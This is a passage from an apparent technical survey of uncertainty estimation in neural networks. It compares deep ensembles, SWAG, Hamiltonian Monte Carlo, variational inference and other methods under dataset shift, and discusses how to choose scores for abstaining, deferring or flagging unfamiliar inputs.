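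An ensemble can also overestimate its uncertainty. Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, removed the extreme values of two important inputs from the training data and tested on them. On California house prices, scaled from 0 to 1, the deep ensemble had the best NLL, and its typical error was about 0.18, compared with 0.54 for dropout. But its average predicted variance was 0.417, about 13 times its squared error, so its intervals were much too wide on average. A few extreme inputs may account for most of that average. On a diabetes dataset, the same procedure hardly changed any method's errors or uncertainty.

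## Why ensembles usually lead, and when they do not

Deep ensembles performed best in most of the image comparisons, but not on fine-tuned text classifiers or in some regression tests. Researchers have proposed three reasons for their lead. Separately trained networks may make more varied predictions than networks sampled around a single solution. An ensemble may come closer to the Bayesian model average than the methods designed to approximate it. Or an ensemble may simply be a better model, in which case a single network that scores equally well on familiar data would perform as well under shift.

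### Different starts lead to different functions

Two networks can have very different weights and still classify every image alike, in which case averaging their predictions changes nothing. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore compared networks by their predictions as well as their weights. They trained three convolutional networks, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, on CIFAR-10 and repeated some of the tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

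Fort and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starts had weight vectors almost at right angles and made different predictions, while snapshots from a single training run were much more alike. They then sampled networks around one trained solution in four ways: random steps in weight space, dropout masks, a Gaussian with independent weights, and a Gaussian in which weights vary together. Both Gaussians were fitted to weights visited late in training, much as in SWAG. Some samples lay far from the original network in weight space, but their predictions stayed close to that network's and never resembled those of a network from another start.

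A bad network disagrees with a good one just by making random mistakes, so disagreement is informative only at a given accuracy. If two networks with accuracies a and a* make independent errors on a problem with C classes, the share of inputs on which their answers differ is

$$d = a^*(1-a) + a(1-a^*) + (1-a)(1-a^*)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

Two networks that are each 90% accurate on ten classes would disagree on about 19% of inputs if their errors were independent and random. Independently trained networks disagreed less than this, but they combined accuracy and disagreement better than any of the four sampling methods. Their advantage was larger on harder datasets and with stronger networks.

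The next table gives the disagreement, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, among five networks trained on CIFAR-10 when they classify house numbers from SVHN.

| Source of the five networks | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random steps from one solution | 0.155 |
| Snapshots of one training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian with correlated weights | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with independent weights | 0.034 |

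On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, separate training runs again disagreed most, and their lead grew under shift. Fort and colleagues conclude that this disagreement explains Ovadia and colleagues' results, because averaging similar functions cannot reduce overconfidence. Sampling around each ensemble member helped further, though less than adding members did.

The experiment probably understates what a well-tuned SWAG can do. Fort and colleagues repeatedly lowered the learning rate during training, whereas SWAG keeps it fairly high while collecting weights so that the weights spread out. They also tested a cyclical sampling method, which repeatedly raises the learning rate, but its successive solutions were still significantly less diverse than those from separate runs on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

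Random initial weights and random ordering of the training data both made separate runs differ, but the initial weights had the larger effect. Ensembles whose members all start from the same pretrained network lose most or all of the variation from initial weights, which is consistent with their failure on shifted text.

### Ensembles as an approximation to the model average

Wilson and Izmailov, in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, explain the same variety in Bayesian terms. The Bayesian model average is an integral over predictions, so a second setting of the weights adds little to the estimate if it gives the same predictions as the first. A few networks from separate modes can therefore estimate the integral better than hundreds of samples from one mode, even though they represent the posterior crudely.

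Wilson and Izmailov used 200 runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) as the reference in a small regression problem. As they added networks to the ensemble, its predictions quickly moved closer to those of HMC. The predictions from variational inference (VI) stayed about as far from the reference no matter how many samples they drew, because every sample came from the same narrow distribution.

Wilson and Izmailov also answer the objection that an ensemble keeps combining models while a Bayesian average settles on one. The members of a deep ensemble all have the same architecture and training data, and Wilson and Izmailov argue that the members' predictions converge as the data accumulate, in the same way as the posterior does.

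MultiSWAG did better than SWAG or a plain ensemble on heavily corrupted images, as expected if covering more modes improves the approximation. A test on unshifted CIFAR-100 images also suggests that covering more modes helps. Wilson and Izmailov gave 20% of the training images random labels and trained networks of increasing width. As the width grew, the error of a single network fell, rose and fell again; SWAG reduced the rise, and MultiSWAG removed it.

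These results show that covering several modes helps, but they do not show that it helps by bringing predictions closer to the Bayesian ones. Showing that requires a trustworthy reference for the Bayesian predictions on a realistic network.

### A reference posterior for CIFAR-10

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to produce such a reference. HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle on a surface whose height is the negative log posterior. It gives the particle a random push, follows its path in small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule chosen so that, with enough time, the samples come from the true posterior rather than an approximation.

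The amount of computation is enormous because every small step uses the whole training set. For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 steps, or about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran three independent chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, giving 720 networks. This took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data, compared with 500 passes for a single network and 25,000 for an ensemble of 50.

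The table compares HMC with methods that need less compute. Langevin sampling adds noise to ordinary training steps so that the weights keep moving instead of settling. The distance from HMC is again the total variation distance, and the results on corrupted data are averages over all corruptions and severities. For HMC, the distance is between one chain and the other two.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Distance from HMC, clean | Distance from HMC, corrupted |
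|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 0.074 | 0.133 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 0.190 | 0.334 |
| Mean-field VI | 86.5% | 75.4% | 0.136 | 0.245 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 0.115 | 0.220 |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 78.8% | 0.110 | 0.214 |
| Langevin, with momentum and cycles | 89.6% | 76.4% | 0.099 | 0.194 |
| The same, with rescaled steps | 87.5% | 73.4% | 0.111 | 0.205 |

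On clean images, HMC was more accurate than the ensemble and had a better likelihood. It was also better at detecting images from classes it had not been trained on, with an AUROC of 0.881 on house numbers against 0.853 for the ensemble. But on corrupted images, it was on average no more accurate than a single network, and it was less accurate when the corruption was severe. With the heaviest pixelation, it classified 44% of the images correctly, compared with 69% for a single network.

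The ensemble's predictions were closer to HMC's than mean-field VI's were, as Wilson and Izmailov would expect. But closeness to HMC does not explain why the ensemble did well on corrupted images, because HMC did badly on them. On those images, the methods in the last two rows of the table are both closer to HMC than plain Langevin sampling is, and both are less accurate than Langevin sampling.

The result for plain Langevin sampling also complicates the explanation based on separate modes. The method beat the ensemble of 50 on clean and corrupted images with fewer than half as many training passes, although it used 900 sampled networks at test time. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that even a single HMC chain, which is very unlikely to jump between isolated modes, visited networks with quite different predictions. The posterior evidently has connected regions containing networks that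 make varied predictions. A Gaussian fitted around one solution misses most of this variety, but a method that can move far enough through such a region may not need several starting points.

All these networks were trained without data augmentation, and a single network's accuracy of 83.4% is weak by ordinary standards. The size of each method's advantage may differ with a modern training recipe.

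### How far the reference can be trusted

Seligmann and colleagues note the criticism that separate chains are inconsistent. Three perfect samplers would give nearly the same predictions. In the study's own results, one chain and the other two chose the same class for 94% of clean images but only 86% of corrupted ones.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues also compared the variation between chains with the variation within them, using a statistic that is close to 1 when the chains are indistinguishable. The statistic was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10. It was very large for some of the weights, so the chains were sampling from different regions of weight space. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can prove such a sampler has found all the important parts of a posterior.

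Small differences in closeness to HMC are meaningless because the HMC chains also differ from one another. On corrupted images, the chains are 0.133 apart, so a method at a distance of 0.203 from HMC is not demonstrably closer to the true posterior than one at 0.214. HMC's poor accuracy under corruption is harder to dismiss as sampling error, because accuracy varied by only about one percentage point between chains and was also poor in much smaller networks. On handwritten digits with impulse noise, a small network's accuracy was 90.7% with 100 samples and 91.3% with 1,200.

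### A competition to match the reference

A competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, asked entrants in 2021 to reproduce HMC's predictions as closely as possible. *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) is its organisers' account. Shen and colleagues list the three winning methods, all of which average over several networks or several approximations:

1. An ensemble of models trained with an early version of IVON, the form of VI that uses natural gradients.
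2. MultiSWAG combined with Langevin sampling.
3. A sequential version of the anchored ensemble, which pulls its members towards draws from the prior.

The margins were small. On CIFAR-10, the winner chose the same class as HMC for 78.7% of the images, the runner-up for 77.8% and the third entry for 77.3%. The runner-up did slightly better than the winner on a set of medical images.

In *Diversity is All You Need to Improve Bayesian Model Averaging*, Grewal and Bui brought a deep ensemble's predictions closer to HMC's by making its members more diverse. Their method led the competition at one stage but was not among the final winners. Their results and the winners' are good evidence that covering several solutions helps approximate the Bayesian average.

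### Pixels that never vary in training

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explain why HMC does so badly on corrupted images. Their simplest case is a pixel near the edge of a handwritten digit that is black, with value zero, in every training image. The weight w attached to it always gets multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the probability of the training labels. If the prior treats w as independent of the other weights, θ′, the posterior is

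$$p(w, \theta' \mid D) \;\propto\; p(D \mid \theta')\, p(\theta')\, p(w)$$

The data D do not affect the factor for w, so the posterior for w is the same as its prior. Every network sampled from the posterior therefore has a random value for w. This does no harm until a test image has a non-zero value at the pixel that w multiplies.

Suppose 50 pixels are always zero in training, each weight has a Gaussian prior with variance 1, and noise sets all 50 pixels to 1 in a test image. The noise changes the input to each first-layer unit of a sampled network by the sum of 50 independent random numbers, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. In a network with only one layer, that input is the logit itself, and a change of 7 in a logit can easily turn a confident "3" into a confident "8". With a prior variance of 1/100, which Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues used in most of their main experiments,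 the standard deviation would be about 0.71.

Averaging over many sampled networks does not remove the effect. The random changes would cancel if the network were linear in its weights, but a ReLU unit replaces negative inputs with zero and passes positive ones on unchanged. In the example with variance 1, a unit whose input would be zero without these changes therefore has an average output of about 2.8.

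In an ordinary network trained with weight decay, the same weights go to zero because they do not help to fit the labels and any other value incurs a penalty. Those pixels then have no effect on the network's output, whatever they contain. Without weight decay, the weights would stay at their random initial values.

The argument extends from black pixels to any linear relationship that holds throughout the training data. For example, if two neighbouring pixels always have the same value x, their contribution is (w₁ + w₂)x. The data constrain the sum of the two weights but not their difference, which stays random under the posterior. If a corruption makes the pixels differ, this random difference affects the network's predictions. In convolutional networks, the same reasoning applies to the small image patches that the first layer processes.

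Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested this by adding noise to digits only along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The ordinary network was very robust to this noise, but the HMC average was not. When the noise was along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were similarly robust. The theory also predicts which corruptions do the most harm. Random noise breaks the relationships between pixels, while shifting an image sideways leaves small patches mostly unchanged. HMC performed far better on shifted digits than on noisy ones.

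### Why cruder methods are less affected

A deep ensemble averages ordinary networks, so weight decay protects every member by shrinking its irrelevant weights. MC dropout also starts from an ordinary network. SWAG fits a Gaussian to weights from late in training, when weight decay has already made the irrelevant ones small, so the Gaussian is narrow in those directions.

Mean-field VI is only partly protected from this problem. It can match the prior exactly for a weight attached to a black pixel, so the problem remains in that case. It cannot match the prior for the difference between two weights when the data constrain their sum, because it treats all weights as independent, so narrowing the sum also narrows the difference. A Gaussian with correlated weights would be closer to the posterior and more exposed to the problem.

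The table gives accuracy on handwritten digits for a small fully connected network. The paper labels the results for clean digits "CIFAR-10", apparently by mistake.

| Test digits | Single network | Mean-field VI | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Scaling | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
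| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

Mean-field VI was much more accurate than HMC under noise, brightness changes and stripes, and about equally accurate under blur and scaling. It also beat the single network on three corruptions. Similarly, it had good results on shifted digits in the 2019 benchmark.

The same reasoning suggests that a Laplace approximation over all the weights is vulnerable, because its variance is close to the prior's wherever the data do not constrain the weights. A last-layer version avoids the problem with unused pixels because it keeps the first layer fixed. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

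Small training sets should make the problem worse, since fewer examples constrain fewer directions. With 50 training digits, HMC was 53.4% accurate and an ordinary network 66.4%, but with 1,000 digits both were about 90% accurate.

### Changing the prior

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose a prior that gives the first-layer weights little freedom in directions where the training inputs do not vary. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the prior, which they call EmpCov, is

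$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

Here α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs never vary, Σ contributes nothing, so the prior variance is only ε. A sampled weight in that direction stays near zero, as it would with weight decay. The calculation uses the training inputs but not their labels.

With this prior, HMC became competitive with a deep ensemble for a fully connected network on digits and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For a convolutional network on digits, HMC's accuracy rose from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. Accuracy barely improved under fog or added brightness, which raise the image's average value. A second prior, which limits the sum of the weights in each filter, helped greatly with both. Under reduced contrast on CIFAR-10, HMC with the first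 prior still did worse than a single network.

A defender of Bayesian methods can fairly blame the prior rather than the averaging, but the best prior depends on the shift. In tests of related priors, stronger restrictions on low-variation directions helped with noise, while weaker restrictions were better for shifted digits and fog. Other standard priors, with different widths and heavier tails, did not solve the problem. A closer approximation to the posterior can therefore make predictions under shift worse, unless the prior rules out harmful responses to that shift.

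### Is an ensemble just a better model?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, question whether disagreement among their members gives ensembles any special advantage under shift. They accept that an ensemble is better than its own members, but they compare it with a different single network that scores the same on familiar data.

They first split an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. Let U(p) = 1 − Σ p_c², which is 0 when a network is certain and grows as its probabilities spread out. For M members with predictions p_m and average p̄,

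$$U(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U(p_m) + \sum_c \mathrm{Var}_m\big[p_m(c)\big]$$

Suppose one ensemble member gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5 each. The two members' uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The averaged prediction, 0.7 and 0.3, has an uncertainty of 0.42. The additional 0.08 comes from the disagreement between the members.

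Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement among ensemble members helps identify unfamiliar data once the members' average uncertainty is taken into account. They used ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. Disagreement was higher on shifted images overall, as Fort and colleagues had found, but among images with the same average member uncertainty, it was nearly the same for familiar and shifted data. The differences were at most a few percentage points or were not statistically significant.

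This is also a problem for the Bayesian account. Abe and colleagues computed an exact Bayesian average in a simpler setting and found higher disagreement on unfamiliar inputs, even after allowing for noise in the outcome. They conclude that ensemble members are not true samples from a posterior and advise caution in interpreting disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

Their next test relies on the fact that an ensemble's Brier score is lower than its members' average by exactly the variance term above, so disagreement on an input measures how much averaging improves the score there. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set. Both also improved over a single ResNet-18 on largely the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and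 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as between two ensembles with matching scores.

Finally, they plotted scores on shifted data against scores on familiar data for 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet. For accuracy, the single networks lay close to a straight line, so a network's accuracy on familiar images largely predicted its accuracy on shifted ones. The ensembles lay on almost the same line, with coefficients that differed by at most 1%. They also showed no extra robustness in NLL, Brier score or a squared measure of calibration error. The same was true of ensembles that mixed architectures, and of MC dropout and BatchEnsemble. Ordinary ECE was not useful here because a network's ECE on familiar data hardly predicted its ECE on shifted data.

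### Objections to the matched comparison

One practical objection is that someone must find a larger network that matches the ensemble's score, which Abe and colleagues admit is not always straightforward. Doubling the network's width was not enough in the 2019 benchmark. Training the same network five times requires no such search and improves the result fairly reliably.

A second objection concerns what Abe and colleagues held constant. Disagreement and member uncertainty rise together on shifted data, so disagreement may add little information about whether an image is unfamiliar. But it still lowers the ensemble's confidence when the members are overconfident. A single network needs another correction to do this, and a fixed temperature is not always enough.

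Evidence also suggests that scores on familiar data do not determine robustness for every kind of method. In the HMC study, HMC and Langevin sampling with momentum and cycles were both 89.6% accurate on clean images, but on corrupted images HMC was 70.9% accurate and the Langevin method 76.4%. SWAG likewise degraded less under corruption than a deep ensemble in Seligmann and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, because it was less confident throughout. The linear relationship that Abe and colleagues found holds for ordinarily trained networks and ensembles of them, but not for every way of sampling weights.

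In their 2026 review, Gillis and Trappenberg still attribute the ensembles' success to covering several modes, though they cite Abe and colleagues as a caution. Under both views, variety among the members makes an ensemble better than a typical member, on both familiar and shifted data. Whether the ensemble beats another method depends on how good that method is, so a comparison should include the strongest single network that the same budget allows.

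### When the members make the same mistake

An ensemble gains nothing from members that are wrong in the same way. Members can share errors because training keeps them close together, as in BatchEnsemble, whose members made nearly identical predictions in small networks. Networks trained from separate random starts can also share errors if the training data contain a shortcut that all of them learn.

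Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested such a shortcut with a version of the digits in which ten added pixels reveal the class of every training image. The table gives accuracy on the test images, which lack this clue.

| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.7% | 48.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.7% | 73.0% |
| HMC, Gaussian prior | 90.8% | 64.3% |
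| HMC, EmpCov prior | 87.0% | 64.4% |

For the fully connected network, the ensemble was no more accurate than a single network and had the same log-likelihood. HMC with the Gaussian prior was the most accurate, although its log-likelihood was slightly worse. For the convolutional network, the ensemble gained 24 percentage points in accuracy and easily beat HMC, so its members must have relied on the added pixels to different degrees.

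The EmpCov prior did not help here, although it had repaired much of the damage from noise. The added pixels vary widely between training images, so this prior allows them large weights, and the predictions change when those pixels go dark.

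## How the ranking changes with the decision

A method's rank also depends on which decision a system makes with the method's uncertainty estimate. The system may decline an input because its answer is probably wrong, flag an input that is unlike its training data, or hand over an input that a better predictor would handle better. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows that each decision has a different ideal score, and that a method that ranks near the top for one decision can rank near the bottom for another.

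### The ideal score for each decision

Let p be the true class probabilities for an input and q the network's prediction. Under the log loss, the network's expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[-\log q(y)]}_{\text{risk}} = \underbrace{H(p)}_{\text{unavoidable loss}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}_{\text{regret}}$$

The first part of the loss remains even with the best possible predictor, because the outcome is uncertain. The second part, the regret, is the extra loss caused by errors in the network's probabilities.

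A system should decline the inputs with the highest risk if the goal is the lowest loss on the answers it keeps, and those with the highest regret if the goal is answers as close as possible to the best predictor's. The ideal score for flagging unfamiliar inputs is the density ratio, which measures how much more common an input is in the unfamiliar source than in the training source and does not depend on the labels.

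The three photographs below show how these scores conflict. The first and third together form an example from Paplhám and colleagues, with invented density ratios. The second is an added case.

| Photograph | True probability of "cat" | Network's probability | Risk | Regret | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred animal, a common kind of picture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Clear cat in a rare setting | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 |
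| Clear cat in an ordinary setting | 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |

The first photograph is noisy but familiar, and the second is rare but easy. Ordering by risk puts the noisy one first, while a detector of unfamiliar inputs flags the rare one first. Ordering by regret puts the third photograph ahead of both.

Regret matters when the system defers to an expert who sees the same input. If the expert were the best possible predictor, handing over an input would reduce the expected loss by exactly the regret. Handing over the blurred photograph would not reduce it, because the expert could only guess too. If the expert can take a second photograph, risk is probably the better criterion for deferring.

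Some systems must limit both risk and regret. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the ideal score for these systems is a weighted sum, (1 − λ) × unavoidable loss + λ × regret, with λ between ½ and 1. The score ranks inputs by risk at λ = ½ and by regret alone at λ = 1.

The conflict remains even when the scores are exact. Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional regression problem in which they knew every ideal score exactly, and used each score to select 20% of the inputs. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of inputs in both divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.26 for risk and regret, and at most 0.01 for risk and the density ratio.

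### Fourteen methods on images with repeated labels

Measuring regret requires the true class probabilities, which ordinary datasets do not contain. CIFAR-10H approximates them with about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Paplhám and colleagues treated each class's share of an image's labels as its true probability. They compared fourteen methods on ResNet-18, with three seeds each, and scored each method by its estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

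For selective prediction and regret, they normalised the area under each curve so that 0 is the ideal ordering of that network's predictions and 1 is a random ordering. For unfamiliar inputs, they used AUROC, with CIFAR-100 photographs as the near set and images such as house numbers and textures as the far sets. The table gives the ranks of seven of the fourteen methods, using the log loss. An evidential network is a single network trained to output a distribution over class probabilities in one pass.

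| Method | Near inputs | Far inputs | Selective prediction | Regret, normalised | Regret, raw area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Laplace, last layer | 4 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| BatchEnsemble | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Evidential network | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| MC dropout, rate 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| VI | 9 | 13 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| SWAG | 11 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Across all fourteen methods, the rank correlation between regret and the detection of unfamiliar inputs was 0.18 for near inputs and 0.04 for far ones. Without NatPN, which came last on all three tasks, these correlations fall to about −0.03 and −0.20. The rankings by regret and by selective prediction were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.96.

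The disagreement between tasks is real, because the rankings are too stable for noise to explain the low correlations. Paplhám and colleagues compared the regret rankings from different seeds and found an average correlation of 0.93. The rankings for near and far inputs were similarly stable, at 0.91. Fourteen methods are too few to measure the disagreement precisely, however, and the researchers note that any correlation below 0.53 is indistinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

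Regret and selective prediction agree largely because of the data. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up about 69% of the risk, and the two ranked the images almost identically. They differ more when a network's probabilities are close to the annotators', because most of the remaining risk is then unavoidable. On one set of tree photographs, with networks trained on the full distribution of votes, regret was only 23% of the risk, and the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.25.

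The conflict with detection is also weaker on some data. The median correlation between regret and detection was 0.21 on the specialist image collections with stable rankings. On a task of estimating age from faces, it was 0.64 for near inputs and 0.47 for far ones.

### What the regret ranking leaves out

The normalised score measures only how well a method orders its own mistakes. The evidential network came first on it but had the largest raw area, 0.81 against 0.14 for the deep ensemble, because its predictions were much further from the annotators' votes. The raw area is the better measure for choosing a whole system, and the ensemble came third on it. SWAG came first on the raw area too, but its accuracy was 90.0%, against 95.9% for the ensemble.

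The ranking also depends on the loss. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 and the network predicts 0.55. The regret is 0.29 under the log loss and 0.245 under the Brier score, but zero if the loss depends only on the chosen class, because "cat" is still the best choice. On CIFAR-10H, the correlations between the regret rankings under these three losses were only 0.25 to 0.44. The evidential network ranked first under the log loss but thirteenth under the Brier score.

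With the log loss, total uncertainty was at least as good as the epistemic estimate for finding images with high regret, for all fourteen methods, even though the epistemic estimate was designed for regret. The ensemble's normalised area was 0.450 with total uncertainty and 0.478 with mutual information. This is less surprising given how similarly risk and regret order these images, but a user gained nothing here from separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

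For a comparison under shift, the main limit of the study by Paplhám and colleagues is that it measured risk and regret only on unshifted test images. It also used only one architecture per dataset. People's votes are an imperfect substitute for the truth, because a share near one half has a standard error of about seven percentage points with fifty votes, and annotators can all misread a tiny photograph in the same way. The measured regret also includes errors from the architecture and the training procedure, which more data might not remove.

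They also tested a fourth use of uncertainty, active learning, in which a developer chooses which inputs to label before retraining. Even the true regret was a poor basis for this choice. On seven specialist image collections, standard scores such as entropy led to better retrained networks in 79 of 81 comparisons. The best input to label is the one that most improves the network across all inputs, and labelling an unusual image with high regret may do little to improve predictions on other images.

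### Earlier results on ImageNet

Mucsányi and colleagues found in 2024 that the best method depends on the task. They tested eighteen methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and five seeds, and tried up to fourteen ways of turning each method's output into one number.

- Detecting corrupted images: the Mahalanobis method did best. It measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes.
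- Telling wrong answers from right ones: two evidential methods did best, and most others stayed within 0.014 of the single network's AUROC.
- Calibration: the Laplace approximation and temperature scaling did much better than the single network, although they were no better at spotting errors.
- Abstaining: nearly all methods scored about the same, and few beat the single network. The evidential methods lost their advantage here because their networks were less accurate.

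Part of this specialisation came from the data available to each method. The Mahalanobis detector was trained on the same kinds and severity of corruption as the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level. It also did not help find errors on ordinary images. Laplace and temperature scaling both used validation data to adjust their confidence.

Mucsányi and colleagues also split each prediction's entropy into the average member entropy, meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information, meant to measure epistemic uncertainty. If the two parts measured different things, they should often rank the images differently. Their rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet for all twelve methods that allow the split, and at least 0.93 on CIFAR-10 for eleven of the twelve.

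Paplhám and colleagues object that a high correlation is not necessarily a failure, because networks tend to make mistakes on images that people also find ambiguous. On CIFAR-10H, the true unavoidable loss and the true regret had a correlation of 0.87, which explains much of the CIFAR-10 result. The objection is weaker for ImageNet, where Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that the data alone would produce a correlation of at most 0.45.

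The methods also ranked differently on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On nine of thirteen tasks, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.5 or less. Since the main results of Paplhám and colleagues come from CIFAR-10, the order in their table may not hold for larger images and more classes.

### The probly benchmark

Hofman and colleagues used their probly package to benchmark methods on two of these decisions. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, averaged over three runs. The selective prediction score is the accuracy of the answers the model keeps, averaged over all rejection rates. The other two columns give AUROC. Higher is better in every column.

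| Method | Selective prediction | Near inputs | Far inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| MC dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| VI | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Laplace | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.912 | 0.751 | 0.761 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

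Only six of the 23 other methods scored higher than the single network at selective prediction, and the best of them, the ensemble, gained just 0.008. The ensemble's gain was 0.041 for far inputs but only 0.006 for near ones. All the networks started from pretrained ImageNet weights, which may have made the ensemble's members more alike.

Laplace was as good as the ensemble at detecting far inputs but worse than a single network at selective prediction, which means deciding which answers to keep. Choosing Laplace for selective prediction because of its detection score would therefore have made the system worse than using a single network. The credal wrapper, which treats an ensemble's predictions as a set of possibilities instead of averaging them, was better than the plain ensemble at detection and slightly worse at selective prediction.

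Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles for a user who needs one method for every task. If training several networks takes too much compute, they suggest DDU, a single network that measures how unusual an image's internal features are. DDU did well on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it was far worse than the plain network for near inputs, and it was the worst method at detecting corrupted images in the tests by Mucsányi and colleagues.

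The measure used to turn a method's samples into a score can matter more than the method. With entropy-based disagreement, the ensemble's AUROC on NINCO, one of the near sets, was 0.849. A second measure averages the gap between each member's highest probability and the probability that member gives to the ensemble's chosen class. With this measure, the ensemble's AUROC fell to 0.780, below the 0.840 that dropout reached with the entropy-based measure. The second measure is zero whenever all members choose the same class, which they do for most familiar images and most unfamiliar ones. For selective prediction, the choice of measure made little difference to the ensemble.

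### Deciding when to defer

If a system must sometimes defer, its developer should first write down what happens to a deferred input, because that determines which score and test to use.

| Action | Ideal quantity | Scores to try | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give no answer | risk | 1 minus confidence, or total entropy | loss on the answers kept |
| Ask an expert who sees the same input | regret | total entropy and mutual information | loss of the model and expert together |
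| Flag an unfamiliar input | density ratio | mutual information, entropy, or distance between features | detection of the kind of input expected |

The uncertainty measure should also match how the task penalizes mistakes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) proves that selective prediction orders inputs best when the measure comes from the same loss as the task. If all that matters is whether the predicted class is correct, the matching measure is 1 minus the confidence. In Hofman and colleagues' ImageNet test, switching Laplace from entropy to this measure cut its average error among the kept answers from 8.4% to 7.8%.

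The test data should then contain the shift that the developer expects, because evidence is mixed on how well uncertainty estimates separate right answers from wrong ones under shift. Mucsányi and colleagues found that this separation stayed almost constant on ImageNet as corruption reduced accuracy to below 25%, but deteriorated along with accuracy on CIFAR-10. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also reports that separation worsened as shift increased, in a small synthetic problem and on the Camelyon17 tissue slides. In those experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but did not fix the separation, whereas deep ensembles did improve it.

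A confidence threshold fixed in advance can fail under dataset shift, even if the model ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. If accuracy falls to 25% and at most 5% of the answers the system gives may be wrong, it can answer at most about 26% of the inputs (0.25 / 0.95), even if the threshold let through 80% of familiar inputs.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which proposes a system for decisions by language models, describes a careful way to set a threshold. The method uses one half of the calibration data to propose thresholds, then tests them on the other half from strictest to most permissive. A threshold passes if a 90% upper confidence bound on its error rate is below the limit, and testing stops at the first failure. Suppose the limit is 5% and a threshold accepts 200 answers. If 4 are wrong, the bound is about 4% and the threshold passes. If 8 are wrong, the observed error rate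 is 4%, but the bound is about 6.4%, so the threshold fails.

This calculation assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Conformal risk control, a related method that Lawal and colleagues discuss, similarly requires the two to be exchangeable, and dataset shift breaks that condition. *SHIFT-JEV* therefore sets one threshold on familiar data and another on data with a stand-in shift. It applies the stricter threshold to unknown inputs and after an alarm that the data have changed.

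The design uses distance from the training data only to choose which threshold applies. Distance is not part of the risk score, because some unfamiliar inputs are easy and some familiar-looking ones get confident wrong answers. The stricter threshold can make the system more cautious after a detected shift, but it keeps errors within the limit only if the real shift is no more harmful than the stand-in shift.
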